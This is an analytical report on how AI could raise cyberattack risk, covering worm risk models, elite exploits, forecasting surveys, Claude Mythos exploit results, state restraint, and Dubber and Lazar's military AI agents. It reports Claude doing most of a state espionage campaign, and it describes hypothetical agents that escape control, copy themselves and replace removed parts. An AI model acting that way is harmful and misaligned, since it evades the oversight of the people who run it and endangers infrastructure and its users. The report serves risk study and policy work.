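The first two properties let a worm spread by itself. Administrator control lets it destroy backups as well as files. The last property determines how far it can go.

Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because a single missing skill seems to hold attackers back. Espionage or an attack on a power grid requires a much wider range of skills, so an AI system that supplied one of them would change less.

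Prices are part of their evidence that few hackers can write elite exploits. Brokers who resell exploits to governments pay roughly $1 million to $7 million for an elite one, while the ransomware component that encrypts a victim's files sells for about $1,000. If tens of thousands of freelance hackers could write elite exploits, the added supply would sharply lower the price. The buyers include intelligence agencies, so even some states must find these exploits hard or slow to write.

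A high price doesn't prove a high cost, though, since a seller can charge whatever a desperate buyer will pay. Halstead and Righetti therefore also estimate what the US National Security Agency (NSA) spent developing EternalBlue, an elite exploit against Windows. The work reportedly took NSA analysts nearly a year. Outsiders don't know how many analysts worked on it, but guesses of one to five give a cost between about $200,000 and $900,000. A rich criminal gang could afford that, but it is far beyond a hobbyist's means.

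The study's expert reviewers doubted that a worm needs an elite exploit. An attacker might combine many weaker exploits, or spread the worm in a way that requires some action by users but still reaches a great many of them. If so, AI could make destructive worms easier to create before it could write an elite exploit, and a developer who tested only for elite exploits would miss this risk.

### The leak of 2017

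The best evidence that the exploit is the hard part comes from the leak of EternalBlue, which the NSA had by 2012 at the latest and used for spying for at least five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers stole it along with other NSA tools. The NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, the Shadow Brokers published the tools for anyone to download. North Korea's WannaCry worm followed on 12 May and Russia's NotPetya on 27 June. Both used EternalBlue, and they are the only major worms since 2009 in the dataset that Halstead and Righetti use.

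They treat the leak as a natural experiment, in which one ingredient of a worm became available to anyone while the others stayed as hard to obtain as before. The timing supports this view. Before the leak, researchers had found a February 2017 version of WannaCry that had no means of spreading, and the Russian team had started work on NotPetya in December 2016. Both projects seem to have lacked a component that the leak then supplied.

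Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out another explanation, that Russia or North Korea already had elite exploits and was saving them for espionage, because using one in a worm reveals it to the world. Using the leaked exploit sacrificed little, since Microsoft had already released a patch. Halstead and Righetti think Russia probably could write its own elite exploits and North Korea probably couldn't. Such exploits were scarce under either explanation, but the leak gave an attacker a new skill only if it didn't already have them.

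The leak is also evidence that the exploit isn't the only barrier. Anyone could download EternalBlue, including the hobbyists most likely to want to release a worm, but no amateur is known to have built anything like WannaCry. One unidentified developer did build a worm called EternalRocks from seven of the stolen tools, but gave it no destructive component and shut it down within weeks, when the press noticed. Even WannaCry, the work of a state team, was full of errors. The rest of the work was apparently too hard for most amateurs to finish in the few months before most owners installed the patch.

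AI could be worse than the leak in this respect. The Shadow Brokers released a fixed set of tools with a known fix, but someone whose AI system can write elite exploits can ask for a new one when the first stops working. The same system would probably also help with the rest of the worm because both tasks draw on general coding ability, as Halstead and Righetti point out.

Their median estimates allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. They estimate an 8 per cent chance that an individual professional hacker who already has an elite exploit could complete the worm within a year, and an 85 per cent chance that at least one such hacker would want to release it. If AI gives a quarter of these hackers the exploit and no other help, the yearly chance of an attack from this group is about 0.25 × 0.08 × 0.85, or 1.7 per cent. If AI also does the rest of the work, which is supposedly the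 easy part, the chance is 0.25 × 0.85, or about 21 per cent, roughly twelve times as high.

### What the survey found

Halstead and Righetti also worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey other people. They described a scenario called Elite Exploit Uplift, in which a study at the end of 2025 finds that AI lets 25 per cent of moderately skilled lone hackers develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. They asked respondents to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

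The first wave of responses, in July and August 2025, came from eight cybersecurity experts and 13 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The second wave, after Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that used its Claude model, came from 13 superforecasters but only four experts. The researchers recruited experts they could easily reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the study.

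Experts and forecasters in the first wave estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Under Elite Exploit Uplift, the median expert put it at 41 per cent, 3.5 times as high as without the uplift. The median forecaster put it at 15 per cent, three times as high. The median expert's estimate of the total damage from all such worms in the year rose from $15 billion without the uplift to $67 billion with it, and the median forecaster's rose from $10 billion to $33 billion. These direct estimates suggest that the uplift would multiply the risk by about three to five.

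The multiple is more believable than the dollar figures. Destructive worms have cost about $1 billion a year on average since 2009, so respondents' baselines were at least ten times the historical average. Halstead and Righetti call these baselines implausible and give more weight to their own model, in which the uplift adds roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

A factor of three to five is much smaller than the 250-fold rise in the invented example, partly because the most capable states can already write elite exploits. Those states contribute to the risk with or without AI, and uplift for lone hackers adds to that existing risk. The respondents also doubted that every hacker with an exploit could finish a worm.

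The second wave estimated what each class of attacker could do within 12 months with no further progress in AI. These are the median answers:

| Attacker | Elite exploit: experts | Elite exploit: forecasters | Rest of the worm: experts | Rest of the worm: forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Individual professional | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 7% |
| Team of 10 | 1% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
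| State team of 100 | 27% | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| State team of 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The forecasters and experts agreed about the most and least capable actors but disagreed about those in between. The forecasters' estimate of the chance that a team of ten could manage an elite exploit was 25 times the experts' estimate. The experts also disagreed among themselves about states such as North Korea, with some giving a 1 to 5 per cent chance and several giving more than 50 per cent. AI might matter most for these middle actors, because they already have some of the skill.

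Halstead and Righetti report broad agreement between themselves and the two groups about the size of the risk. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because Halstead and Righetti moved their own estimates towards the survey's answers where the evidence about the middle classes' abilities was ambiguous. The three sets of estimates also imply that the risk comes from different actors, even though the totals are similar.

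### Claude Mythos

According to the study's summary, the median forecaster expected Elite Exploit Uplift in 2029 and the median expert expected it in 2031, but a later chapter gives the dates as 2030 and 2032. When the two groups answered, AI models were good at finding flaws but bad at writing code to exploit them.

Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser during a two-week project with its maker, Mozilla. When Anthropic then asked it to write exploits for them, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and only in a test version with some of the browser's protections removed. In April, Anthropic previewed a new model, Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits from the same flaws.

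Mythos also found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. In another test, it received 21 recently disclosed flaws in the core of Windows and wrote working demonstrations for 18 of them, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release.

None of the exploits Anthropic described met all four conditions for an elite exploit. The closest took full control of a machine over the network without any action by its user, but it worked against FreeBSD, which runs on too few machines to qualify. Expert teams with very large computing budgets produced these results, whereas the scenario involves a moderately skilled person working alone for three months. Halstead and Righetti concluded that nobody had yet met their bar, partly because Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public without strong safeguards.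 They thought a freely downloadable model of the same ability might meet it, and they now call their respondents' dates conservative.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos only to about 150 vetted organisations, so that defenders could use it before attackers did. OpenAI also limited its 5.5-Cyber model to trusted firms. Hindustan Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new phase* (2026) reports that the British government's AI Security Institute thought OpenAI's 5.5 series might be even stronger than Mythos. Anthropic later released Fable, a version of Mythos with strong safeguards against hacking, then suspended it for all users in June after a US export-control directive. Fable has since returned. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked a later version, Claude Fable 5.2, among the best models available.

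AI models therefore have the skill, but a few companies control access to them, which keeps most hackers from using it freely. This barrier is weaker than years of training because a thief can steal a model's weights and a competitor can publish a similar model. The survey's respondents thought safeguards would mostly stop the least skilled attackers. Those attackers are also the most numerous, so the safeguards matter a good deal while they last.

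### From test scores to harm

Mythos's 181 exploits measure capability, and estimating harm from them requires a risk model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models for the research organisation SaferAI, each for a different kind of attack. Their formula resembles the one above. It multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. Counting attempts is an improvement, because AI may let the same gang attack 50 companies in the time it once took to attack five.

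They estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. An attacker has to get in, run code, avoid detection and so on, and a failure at any step can end the attempt. If a hypothetical attack has five steps, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, the whole attack works 0.6⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the time. An AI system that perfects one step raises this only to 13 per cent, while one that raises every step to 80 per cent brings it to 33 per cent. Perfecting one step has a large effect only if that step was much harder than the others, as Halstead and Righetti say of elite exploits.

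These models represent AI capability using two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Murray and colleagues first estimated each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, drawing on threat reports and past cases. They then asked how it would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one of the nine models, discussed their disagreements and answered again. For the other eight, language models gave the estimates in place of experts. A simulation then drew thousands of values from the estimated ranges and combined them into a distribution of yearly damage.

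In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected harm. AI did not consistently favour either weak or strong attackers, and no single factor explained most of the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance that a step would succeed. This is a problem for any such forecast, because benchmark scores are evidence about whether a step will succeed but provide almost no information about how many people will try. The language models generally predicted smaller increases than the humans did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

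AI companies mostly set capability thresholds, adding certain safeguards if a model passes a certain test. Murray and colleagues object that a company cannot know how much its safeguards reduce risk, or whether the reduction is enough, unless it estimates the risk. A threshold also treats each ability separately, although an attack combines several and its effect depends on the attacker and the target. Halstead and Righetti similarly argue that without a risk model, nobody can tell whether a low score means a model is safe or a high score means it is too dangerous.

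The objection is sound, but estimates of yearly damage aren't ready to replace thresholds based on tests. With a test, a company can at least check whether its model has crossed the threshold, and so know when to act. If the plausible range of a damage estimate covers one or two orders of magnitude, the company could use it to justify almost any decision.

### When the work needs a laboratory

Biology is a useful comparison because software attacks lack some of the barriers that protect people from engineered disease. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about accidental or deliberate human-caused epidemics. The median expert put the yearly chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if AI could match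 a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

A fivefold rise is close to what the worm survey found, but it starts from a much lower level. Good written advice is only part of what it takes to make a biological virus, because someone also has to obtain materials and equipment, grow the virus and keep it alive. An experiment may take weeks, and if it fails, the cause may be a contaminated dish that no AI system can see. An exploit is text, so an AI system can write it, try it on a copy of the target, read the error message and try again within minutes, and anyone can copy the result for free.

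Physical work also gives defenders a chance to intervene, because it can require ordering materials, which writing a computer worm does not. The experts thought that mandatory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, together with safeguards on AI models, would bring the risk back down to about 0.4 per cent.

Experts in both surveys also underestimated how soon AI would acquire the skill, judging by results from the next year or so. Most of the biology experts expected AI to reach the virologists' level only after 2030, but a test with the research group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025.

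### What attackers did in 2026

If attacks increase when skill becomes easier to acquire, the attack counts for 2026 should show some sign of it. The most widely repeated figures come from a Financial Times analysis published late in the year, which Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja* summarises in Romanian. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company that tracks cases in which criminals steal data and demand money, counted about 1,500 in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. The number of active groups rose from 33 to 114 between 2020 and 2025.

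Some of the 2026 attackers may have used AI, but the Orange team found no case in which AI ran an automated attack. Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, another account of the same analysis, says instead that none of the incidents the team examined was fully automated. Charl van der Walt, who leads the research, said that AI exposes security problems rather than creating them. The Financial Times analysis attributed the long rise to digitisation, more professional criminals and cryptocurrency, which made ransoms easier to collect.

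The timing also makes it hard to attribute most of the increase to AI. Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2026* counted 4,685 cases in the first nine months of 2025, so the 2026 figure for the same months is 60 per cent higher. But if the total for 2025 was 7,100, its last three months added about 2,400 cases, or 800 a month, compared with a monthly average of about 830 in 2026. Most of the increase had therefore happened before anyone had heard of Mythos, unless Orange later revised its 2025 figures. The largest jump in the series, 89 per cent, came in 2023, when AI could do little of a hacker's work.

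These counts come from websites where gangs name their victims, so they are likely to miss companies that paid quickly. Some of the new groups may also be old ones under new names, as Orange itself warned in a report covered by Boursorama's *Cybersécurité : les extorsions en ligne progressent, les PME en première ligne* (2025).

"Fully automated" is also too strict a test of uplift. Someone who can break into a company only with an AI system's help has received uplift, even if they chose the target and typed every instruction. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, describes two such cases. One hacker broke into nine Mexican government agencies within weeks with help from several AI models. Another, in Ethiopia, got into at least 14 companies in partly automated attacks. Both succeeded at the hacking but struggled to make money from it. AI had supplied the hacking skill, but they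 still lacked the criminal organisation that makes extortion profitable.

Many criminals don't need the rare skill. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, told the Financial Times that hackers mostly use AI for phishing, or tricking people into revealing their passwords. Antena 3 reports that he sees no reason for them to spend money on previously unknown flaws when they can get in for free. This explains why elite exploits have played little part in ordinary crime, but it is less reassuring about the future because the argument depends on exploits staying expensive.

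Evidence from after September points more clearly to AI. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) describes a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October, in which most reported sharp increases in break-ins, often of 30 to 100 per cent. Experts attributed the surge to freely available tools that let AI models carry out long operations almost by themselves. On 13 November the FBI warned about one of these tools, an open-source program for testing security that criminals had used in attacks. According to enikos.gr's *Κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, which draws on the Washington Post, the user supplies a target and the program works out how to attack it, using existing models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Hackers used it to steal the personal details of about 67,000 people from South Korean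 financial institutions. The finding that no attack was fully automated may therefore already be out of date, though the user still chooses the target.

The October figures cover only one month and come from firms that sell help to victims. Sophos and Huntress reported no more incidents than a year earlier. Rapid7 reported 41 per cent more, but the number it considered severe stayed level. This is roughly what one would expect if AI had so far helped many people with modest skills but had not yet given them the abilities of a state.

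The surge has also exposed a shortage of criminals' time. An American company that had agreed to pay a ransom in October had to wait until the gang had time to take the money.

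## Restraint: why states able to do great damage by computer have rarely done it

The strongest states have done little damage by computer, and lack of skill cannot explain why. The United States, China and Russia spy on each other constantly, but they have seldom used their access to break anything. NotPetya is probably the most expensive exception.

AI's effect on this restraint depends on why governments hold back. If they do so because attacks are expensive and often fail, they may no longer hold back once AI makes attacks cheap and reliable. Governments that fear retaliation may continue to hold back however good their tools become.

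### Estonia, Natanz and the Ukrainian grid

In April 2007 the Estonian government moved a Soviet war memorial, the Bronze Soldier, out of the centre of Tallinn. Riots broke out, followed by three weeks of attacks on the websites of the president, parliament, ministries, newspapers and banks. The attackers mainly used denial of service, which means sending a site so many requests that it cannot answer real visitors. *2007 cyber attacks on Estonia*, a case study by the NATO-accredited research centre StratCom COE, estimates that the attacks involved one to two million hijacked computers in 175 jurisdictions. The attacks peaked on 9 May, when Russia celebrates its victory over Nazi Germany, and stopped abruptly ten days later.

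The attacks on Estonia did little lasting damage. NATO StratCom COE estimates the cost in billions of euros, which is hard to believe for an economy that produced about €16 billion that year. Estonia's foreign minister quickly blamed computers in Russian government agencies. Russia denied involvement and refused to help the investigation. Estonia's defence minister later admitted he could not be certain the Kremlin had directed the attacks. An Estonian court convicted one participant, a student in Tallinn, and fined him about $1,640.

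Most analysts attribute the Stuxnet worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has acknowledged it. Work on it had probably begun by 2005, and it reached Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in 2009. It wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's several thousand centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, by making them run at damaging speeds. This delayed Iran's nuclear programme but did not stop it. President George W. Bush reportedly backed the operation because he thought nothing else would keep Israel from bombing the site, so the worm was used in place of a more violent attack.

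The attack on Ukraine's power grid on 23 December 2015 affected far more people, but only for a few hours. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, describes how intruders remotely opened circuit breakers at three regional power companies, all within half an hour. About 225,000 customers lost power, which engineers restored by hand at the substations in one to six hours. The intruders also erased files and disabled equipment, apparently to slow the repairs. CCDCOE's *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the cyber defence centre that NATO allies set up in Tallinn, suggests that the hackers were most likely running a test.

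A second attack, just before midnight on 17 December 2016, cut off about a fifth of the power Kyiv was using for a little over an hour. The security firm Dragos later concluded that the attackers had meant to damage equipment when operators switched the power back on, and that repairs could have taken weeks or months. If Dragos is right, the blackout was short because part of the attack failed, so it should not count as an example of restraint.

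### Whether cyberwar is war

Scholars disagree about what to call such attacks, and some of the disagreement bears on whether states will launch more of them. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), Thomas Rid took his definition of war from the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. An act of war must be at least potentially violent, be a means of forcing an enemy to do something, and have a political purpose. Rid found no computer attack that met all three conditions, and classed the known cases as sabotage, espionage or subversion, which states practised long before they had computers.

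John Stone replied in *Cyber War Will Take Place!* (2013) that violence need not kill anyone. Bombing an empty factory is an act of war, he argued, and using a worm to wreck machinery could be one too. Lucas Kello objected in *The Meaning of the Cyber Revolution* (2013) that a narrow focus on war misses much of the danger, because a state can do serious economic and political harm without violence in Clausewitz's sense.

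In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), Erik Gartzke argued that damage by computer is usually temporary, so a state that cuts off its enemy's power achieves little unless it sends in troops before the power returns. It also can't easily win concessions by threatening an attack, because proving that it can break into a system helps the victim to secure it. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen later found that computer operations between rival states from 2000 to 2014 produced concessions only 4 per cent of the time, typically alongside sanctions or military threats.

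Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) argued that Stuxnet, an operation by strong states against a weaker one, was too complex for most other states to copy. This contradicted the common view that computers let weak states hurt strong ones. Lindsay also argued that covert attacks of this kind appeal most to governments that want to avoid open conflict, which would make Stuxnet's secrecy evidence that deterrence was working.

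Stone is more persuasive about the word "war", since people would readily call it an act of war if aircraft had destroyed the same 1,000 centrifuges. Gartzke's argument is more useful for forecasting because it rests on two facts that AI might change. AI could make temporary damage matter more, since a state that can black out a city every night has less need to break anything permanently. It would do much less to make threats credible, because a government that reveals the AI agents it has hidden in a rival's networks gives the rival a chance to remove them.

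In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states could deter one another from seeking a monopoly on advanced AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, including by computer. Threats of computer sabotage face the same difficulty here, because a rival cannot check whether a secret capability would work.

### Four reasons to hold back

Four explanations for restraint recur in this literature: fear of retaliation, attribution good enough to make that fear real, the cost and unreliability of attacks, and the greater value of spying. A simple model shows how they fit together. A government that weighs only costs and benefits will attack if

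s × B > C + V + p × R

Here B is what a successful attack is worth to the government, and s is the chance that it succeeds. C is the cost of mounting it. V is the value of the secret access that the government would lose because the attack exposed it. R is the harm that the victim's retaliation would do to the government, and p is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker and retaliates.

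The following numbers are invented. Suppose a severe attack on a rival's ports is worth $500 million to a government if it succeeds, has a 20 per cent chance of success and costs $50 million to carry out. The government would also lose access worth $150 million to its spies, and would face an even chance of retaliation costing it $2 billion. A minor attack with the same costs and odds is worth $100 million and risks retaliation costing $100 million. Now suppose AI raises the chance of success to 80 per cent and cuts the cost of carrying out an attack by nine tenths. It also cuts the value of the lost access by nine tenths, because spies can now replace it cheaply.

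| Case | Expected gain, $ million | Expected cost, $ million | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe attack, no AI | 100 | 1,200 | Hold back |
| Severe attack, with AI | 400 | 1,020 | Hold back |
| Severe attack, no AI, chance of retaliation only 10 per cent | 100 | 400 | Hold back |
| Severe attack, with AI, chance of retaliation only 10 per cent | 400 | 220 | Attack |
| Minor attack, no AI | 20 | 250 | Hold back |
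| Minor attack, with AI | 80 | 70 | Attack |

In this example, AI alone leads to more minor attacks, and severe attacks begin only if the attacker also becomes harder to identify. Real governments do not calculate this neatly. They misjudge one another, and some hold back because they think attacks on civilians are wrong. The model is useful mainly for telling the explanations apart, because each predicts a different result when attacks become easier to carry out.

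If fear of retaliation is the main restraint, cheaper tools will lead states to attack more often but to stay below the level at which victims hit back hard. That level has been fairly high. NATO responded to the 2007 attacks on Estonia by sending experts, and no government treated NotPetya as grounds for war. Hybrid CoE's *Cyber deterrence*, a study of Estonia's policy since 2007, credits the country with preventing serious harm from global campaigns that badly hurt others. This is better evidence for good defences than for fear of punishment, since a worm that spreads indiscriminately reaches countries whether or not they might retaliate.

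Retaliation is a credible threat only if the victim can identify the attacker, which can take years. CISA published the US government's attribution of the 2015 Ukrainian blackout to Russia in July 2021, nine months after American prosecutors had charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. Lindsay argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2015) that attribution improves as the stakes rise, because a complex attack on an important target leaves more clues and the victim works harder to find them. A government also doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court in order to retaliate.

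AI could weaken attribution in two ways. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, could imitate another group's language, working hours and habits more consistently than a human team. And if AI raises the number of groups able to carry out an operation from five states to 50 states and gangs, investigators can no longer use its difficulty as a clue to who did it. This explanation therefore predicts more attacks in which the attacker hopes to stay hidden or to put the blame on someone else.

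Computer attacks take a lot of work and are unreliable, which would explain restraint even if no state feared punishment. An attack often has to be tailored to one target, and a software update can undo that work. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is the best test of this explanation, because Russia was already fighting and had much less reason to hold back. It launched an unprecedented number of destructive computer attacks. The most consequential disrupted a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, but the Ukrainians soon found other ways to communicate. Jon Bateman, in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022), judged that physical attacks did multiple orders of magnitude more damage. He thought one reason was that Russia had too few hackers to keep attacking at a high rate. AI agents could do that work, so if this explanation is right, we should expect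 a large increase in attacks.

States can use the same access for spying or sabotage, but a destructive attack usually reveals that access and so can end the spying. In Ryan Maness and colleagues' dataset of publicly attributed operations between states, about 60 per cent were espionage, 28 per cent were disruption and 11 per cent did more serious damage. AI could strengthen or weaken this reason for restraint. It makes stolen files more valuable, because an agent can read them all and send back only what matters, but it also makes each foothold easier to replace, so a state loses less by giving one up.

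### What states did with AI in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented case of a state using AI agents is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations around the world, using Claude to scout them, break in and take data. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making a few important decisions. Only a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

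Two months earlier, about 50 experts had met in Washington to discuss AI and computer attacks. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), they broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had been incremental, but warned that even short periods of autonomy could create new problems of control, escalation and attribution. The Chinese campaign gives some support to both views. AI did most of the work, but the group used it to steal information, as Chinese hackers had done for years. We would expect this given the value of spying, although one campaign that a company happened to catch cannot show how states generally use AI.

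The case is also less encouraging about attribution than it seems. Anthropic could study the group's methods closely because the hackers used its service. A state that runs its own model, or one it has downloaded, leaves no such record with a foreign company.

Iran attacked American infrastructure by computer in 2026, once a war had started. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory issued with six other agencies, reports that since at least March a group linked to Iran had disrupted the small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery in local government, water and energy. The agencies thought the escalation was probably a response to Iran's hostilities with the United States and Israel. A few victims suffered operational disruption and lost money.

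The attackers needed no rare skills, since they used the manufacturers' own software to reach poorly configured controllers over the open internet. But the FBI found that they had disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so machinery could enter an unsafe state without its operators knowing. At one site they left the normal program running and overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits.

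The timing fits fear of retaliation, which should restrain a government less once its enemy is already attacking it. The small scale of the damage fits the cost and unreliability of such attacks, as it does for Russia in Ukraine. Iran may also have held back for fear of worse retaliation, so its record may understate what it could do. Still, these two wars suggest that some of the apparent restraint in peacetime is due to the difficulty of these attacks, which AI can reduce.

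A forecasting question from the same period is less reassuring than it seems. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) covered attacks on critical infrastructure in any G20 country before 1 July 2026. The answer was no, and the 67 forecasters gave a final probability of 4 per cent. The bar for disruption was low, since a two-hour outage, a loss of more than $1 million, or a confirmed break-in to industrial controls that disrupted operations could count.

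Iran's attacks appear to have met the conditions for disruption and for attribution to a state. They most likely failed the condition requiring a credible public report that AI had played a substantial part. The result is therefore weak evidence that states are holding back, and better evidence that Iran could cause this much trouble without any known help from AI. The question also excluded countries outside the G20, such as Poland, where an attack on more than 30 wind and solar farms began ten days after forecasting opened but did not interrupt electricity production.

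Seven weeks after the question closed, the NSA (2026) warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, against Siemens controllers at U.S. sites including energy, water, chemical and food plants. Iran had already disrupted this kind of equipment without AI. The NSA described attackers scouting targets and developing capabilities, but it named no state and reported no disruption. The attackers may have been preparing for sabotage, or they may have been criminals looking for someone to extort.

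### Dubber and Lazar's military agents

A person still has to decide to launch an attack on a water plant. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will build AI agents that plan and carry out whole operations by themselves, and that losing control of one could be catastrophic. They consider this danger more concrete than those in the usual warnings about superintelligence because it requires little beyond existing technology.

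They go through the seven stages of an attack in a standard model from the arms company Lockheed Martin, from scouting the target to achieving the final aim. They write that AI tools could already handle the first six with little or no help, and that only a reliable system to plan and direct the whole operation was still missing. In their example, a government orders an agent to disrupt another country's election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission and learns from stolen documents that staff print the voter rolls a week before the vote. It then wipes the servers and their backups the day before the printing.

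Dubber and Lazar give two reasons why states would use such agents against power, water and fuel systems. Threatening infrastructure is useful for coercion, and an agent could serve as a "dead hand" that strikes back automatically if an enemy destroys the government or cuts it off from the network. A dead hand would appeal most to small states that cannot afford nuclear weapons. Competition would then push governments to deploy agents before testing them properly.

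The danger grows if an agent can copy itself. A robot tank that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, but software can spread to other machines and go on working. Dubber and Lazar describe an agent that divides itself among many computers and replaces any part that defenders remove. They define a catastrophe as an event of roughly the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami or larger.

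They answer three objections. The first is that AI agents are too brittle to work unsupervised. They reply that network traffic follows clear rules, and that WannaCry and NotPetya did enormous damage with no ability to adapt. The second is that defenders would notice such large models moving around. They point to thefts of hundreds of gigabytes that nobody detected in time. The third is that a treaty could ban these agents. They doubt this because the weapons are cheap, their use is easy to deny, and inspection would reveal the secret flaws the weapons depend on.

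The comparison with the worms is weaker than it looks because both were small programs that could run on an ordinary office computer, whereas a capable AI model needs far more memory and processing power. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that spreading a model over many distant machines would slow it down, but they expect engineers to solve this within a few years.

Their account of what states want is also open to doubt. They cite Ben Buchanan's *The Hacker and the State* (2020) on the value of coercion, but Buchanan mainly argues that hacking is better for changing a situation to one's advantage than for sending threats. A dead hand has a similar problem, because it deters nobody unless the enemy knows about it, and an enemy who knows will start searching for it. A government could announce that the agent exists without revealing where it is, but that might sound like a bluff.

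A careful government would therefore have good reasons not to build a dead hand, and NotPetya's spread back to Russian companies is another. But a frightened regime with few other weapons might build one even if it is a poor deterrent, and one badly controlled agent could be enough to do great damage. Fear of retaliation could even encourage such a regime, because the purpose of a dead hand is to threaten retaliation.

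### Accidents involving nuclear weapons

The strongest incentives for restraint would still apply to a state with very capable AI agents. A nuclear exchange would be just as ruinous, and rivals usually have time to talk before a computer attack leads to war. The victim can investigate and negotiate if an agent disrupts banks or hospitals, while a government that deliberately destroys ports or power stations has probably already accepted the risk of a conventional war. Making attacks easier is therefore unlikely to make deliberate escalation much more attractive.

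Accidents are harder to rule out because nuclear command systems are not fully separate from the rest of the military. Herbert Lin's *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021) describes satellites and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces and increasingly include commercial software. Suppose that during a crisis one state sends an agent to disrupt a rival's battlefield communications, and the agent disables a satellite link that also carries missile-launch warnings. The rival's officers would see their warning system fail and have to consider whether a nuclear attack is coming.

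A Russian missile takes about 25 minutes to reach the United States, and in that time American leaders would have to detect the launch, judge its purpose and decide whether to fire their own missiles before losing them. In this situation fear stops being a restraint, because the more a government fears a first strike, the stronger its reason to launch early.

AI agents raise this risk partly by increasing the number of operations against military systems, which creates more chances to hit the wrong system. Operators also understand the agents' failures less well than those of ordinary malicious software, so a commander might approve a limited attack in good faith and be wrong about what the agent will do.

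The cyber threat to American nuclear command systems seems modest at present. Senior commanders have judged it fairly minimal, and the old equipment has few connections through which an attacker could enter. Even so, Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2017 that a flaw in the 1990s could have let outsiders send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The protection from old equipment will also weaken as the military replaces it with faster, better-connected systems. Communication between the United States and Russia has deteriorated too. They extended their crisis link to computer incidents in 2013, but in 2024 the Kremlin said that their hotline was not in use.

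### Attackers who can be threatened

Fear of retaliation is the explanation for restraint most likely to still apply when a state deploys AI, because the government still has territory, trade and armed forces to lose. Attribution will probably remain good enough to sustain that fear after a very large attack, because the victim will investigate hard and few states will have had a motive. Attribution will be less reliable for small attacks, and during a crisis the victim may identify the attacker too late.

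The other two explanations are more fragile, because AI directly makes attacks cheaper and more reliable, and makes secret access easier to replace. Unlike deterrence, these obstacles hinder attackers whoever they are, including terrorists. As AI weakens them, the remaining restraint is deterrence, which works only on attackers who can be found and have something to lose.

This matters more as the technology spreads. The first fully autonomous agents may cost tens of millions of dollars, which would favour the United States and China, but later versions will be cheaper. Police can arrest members of a criminal gang, though seldom if a government shelters them. A terrorist who expects to die has little to fear from punishment. An AI system acting without orders has no cities or trade that others could threaten, so deterrence has to target the people who built or released it.

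States could try to close this gap by holding each government responsible for any agent it releases, even if it passes the agent to a gang or loses control of it. This would give governments a reason to test their agents and build in a way to shut them down. Dubber and Lazar also urge states not to hand such tools to proxies at all. But just as Russia could blame patriotic hackers for the attacks on Estonia, the government behind a future attack could blame a malfunction. The victim would then have to work out both whose agent it was and whether anyone had ordered the attack.

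## Damage: the steps between a compromised computer and a catastrophe

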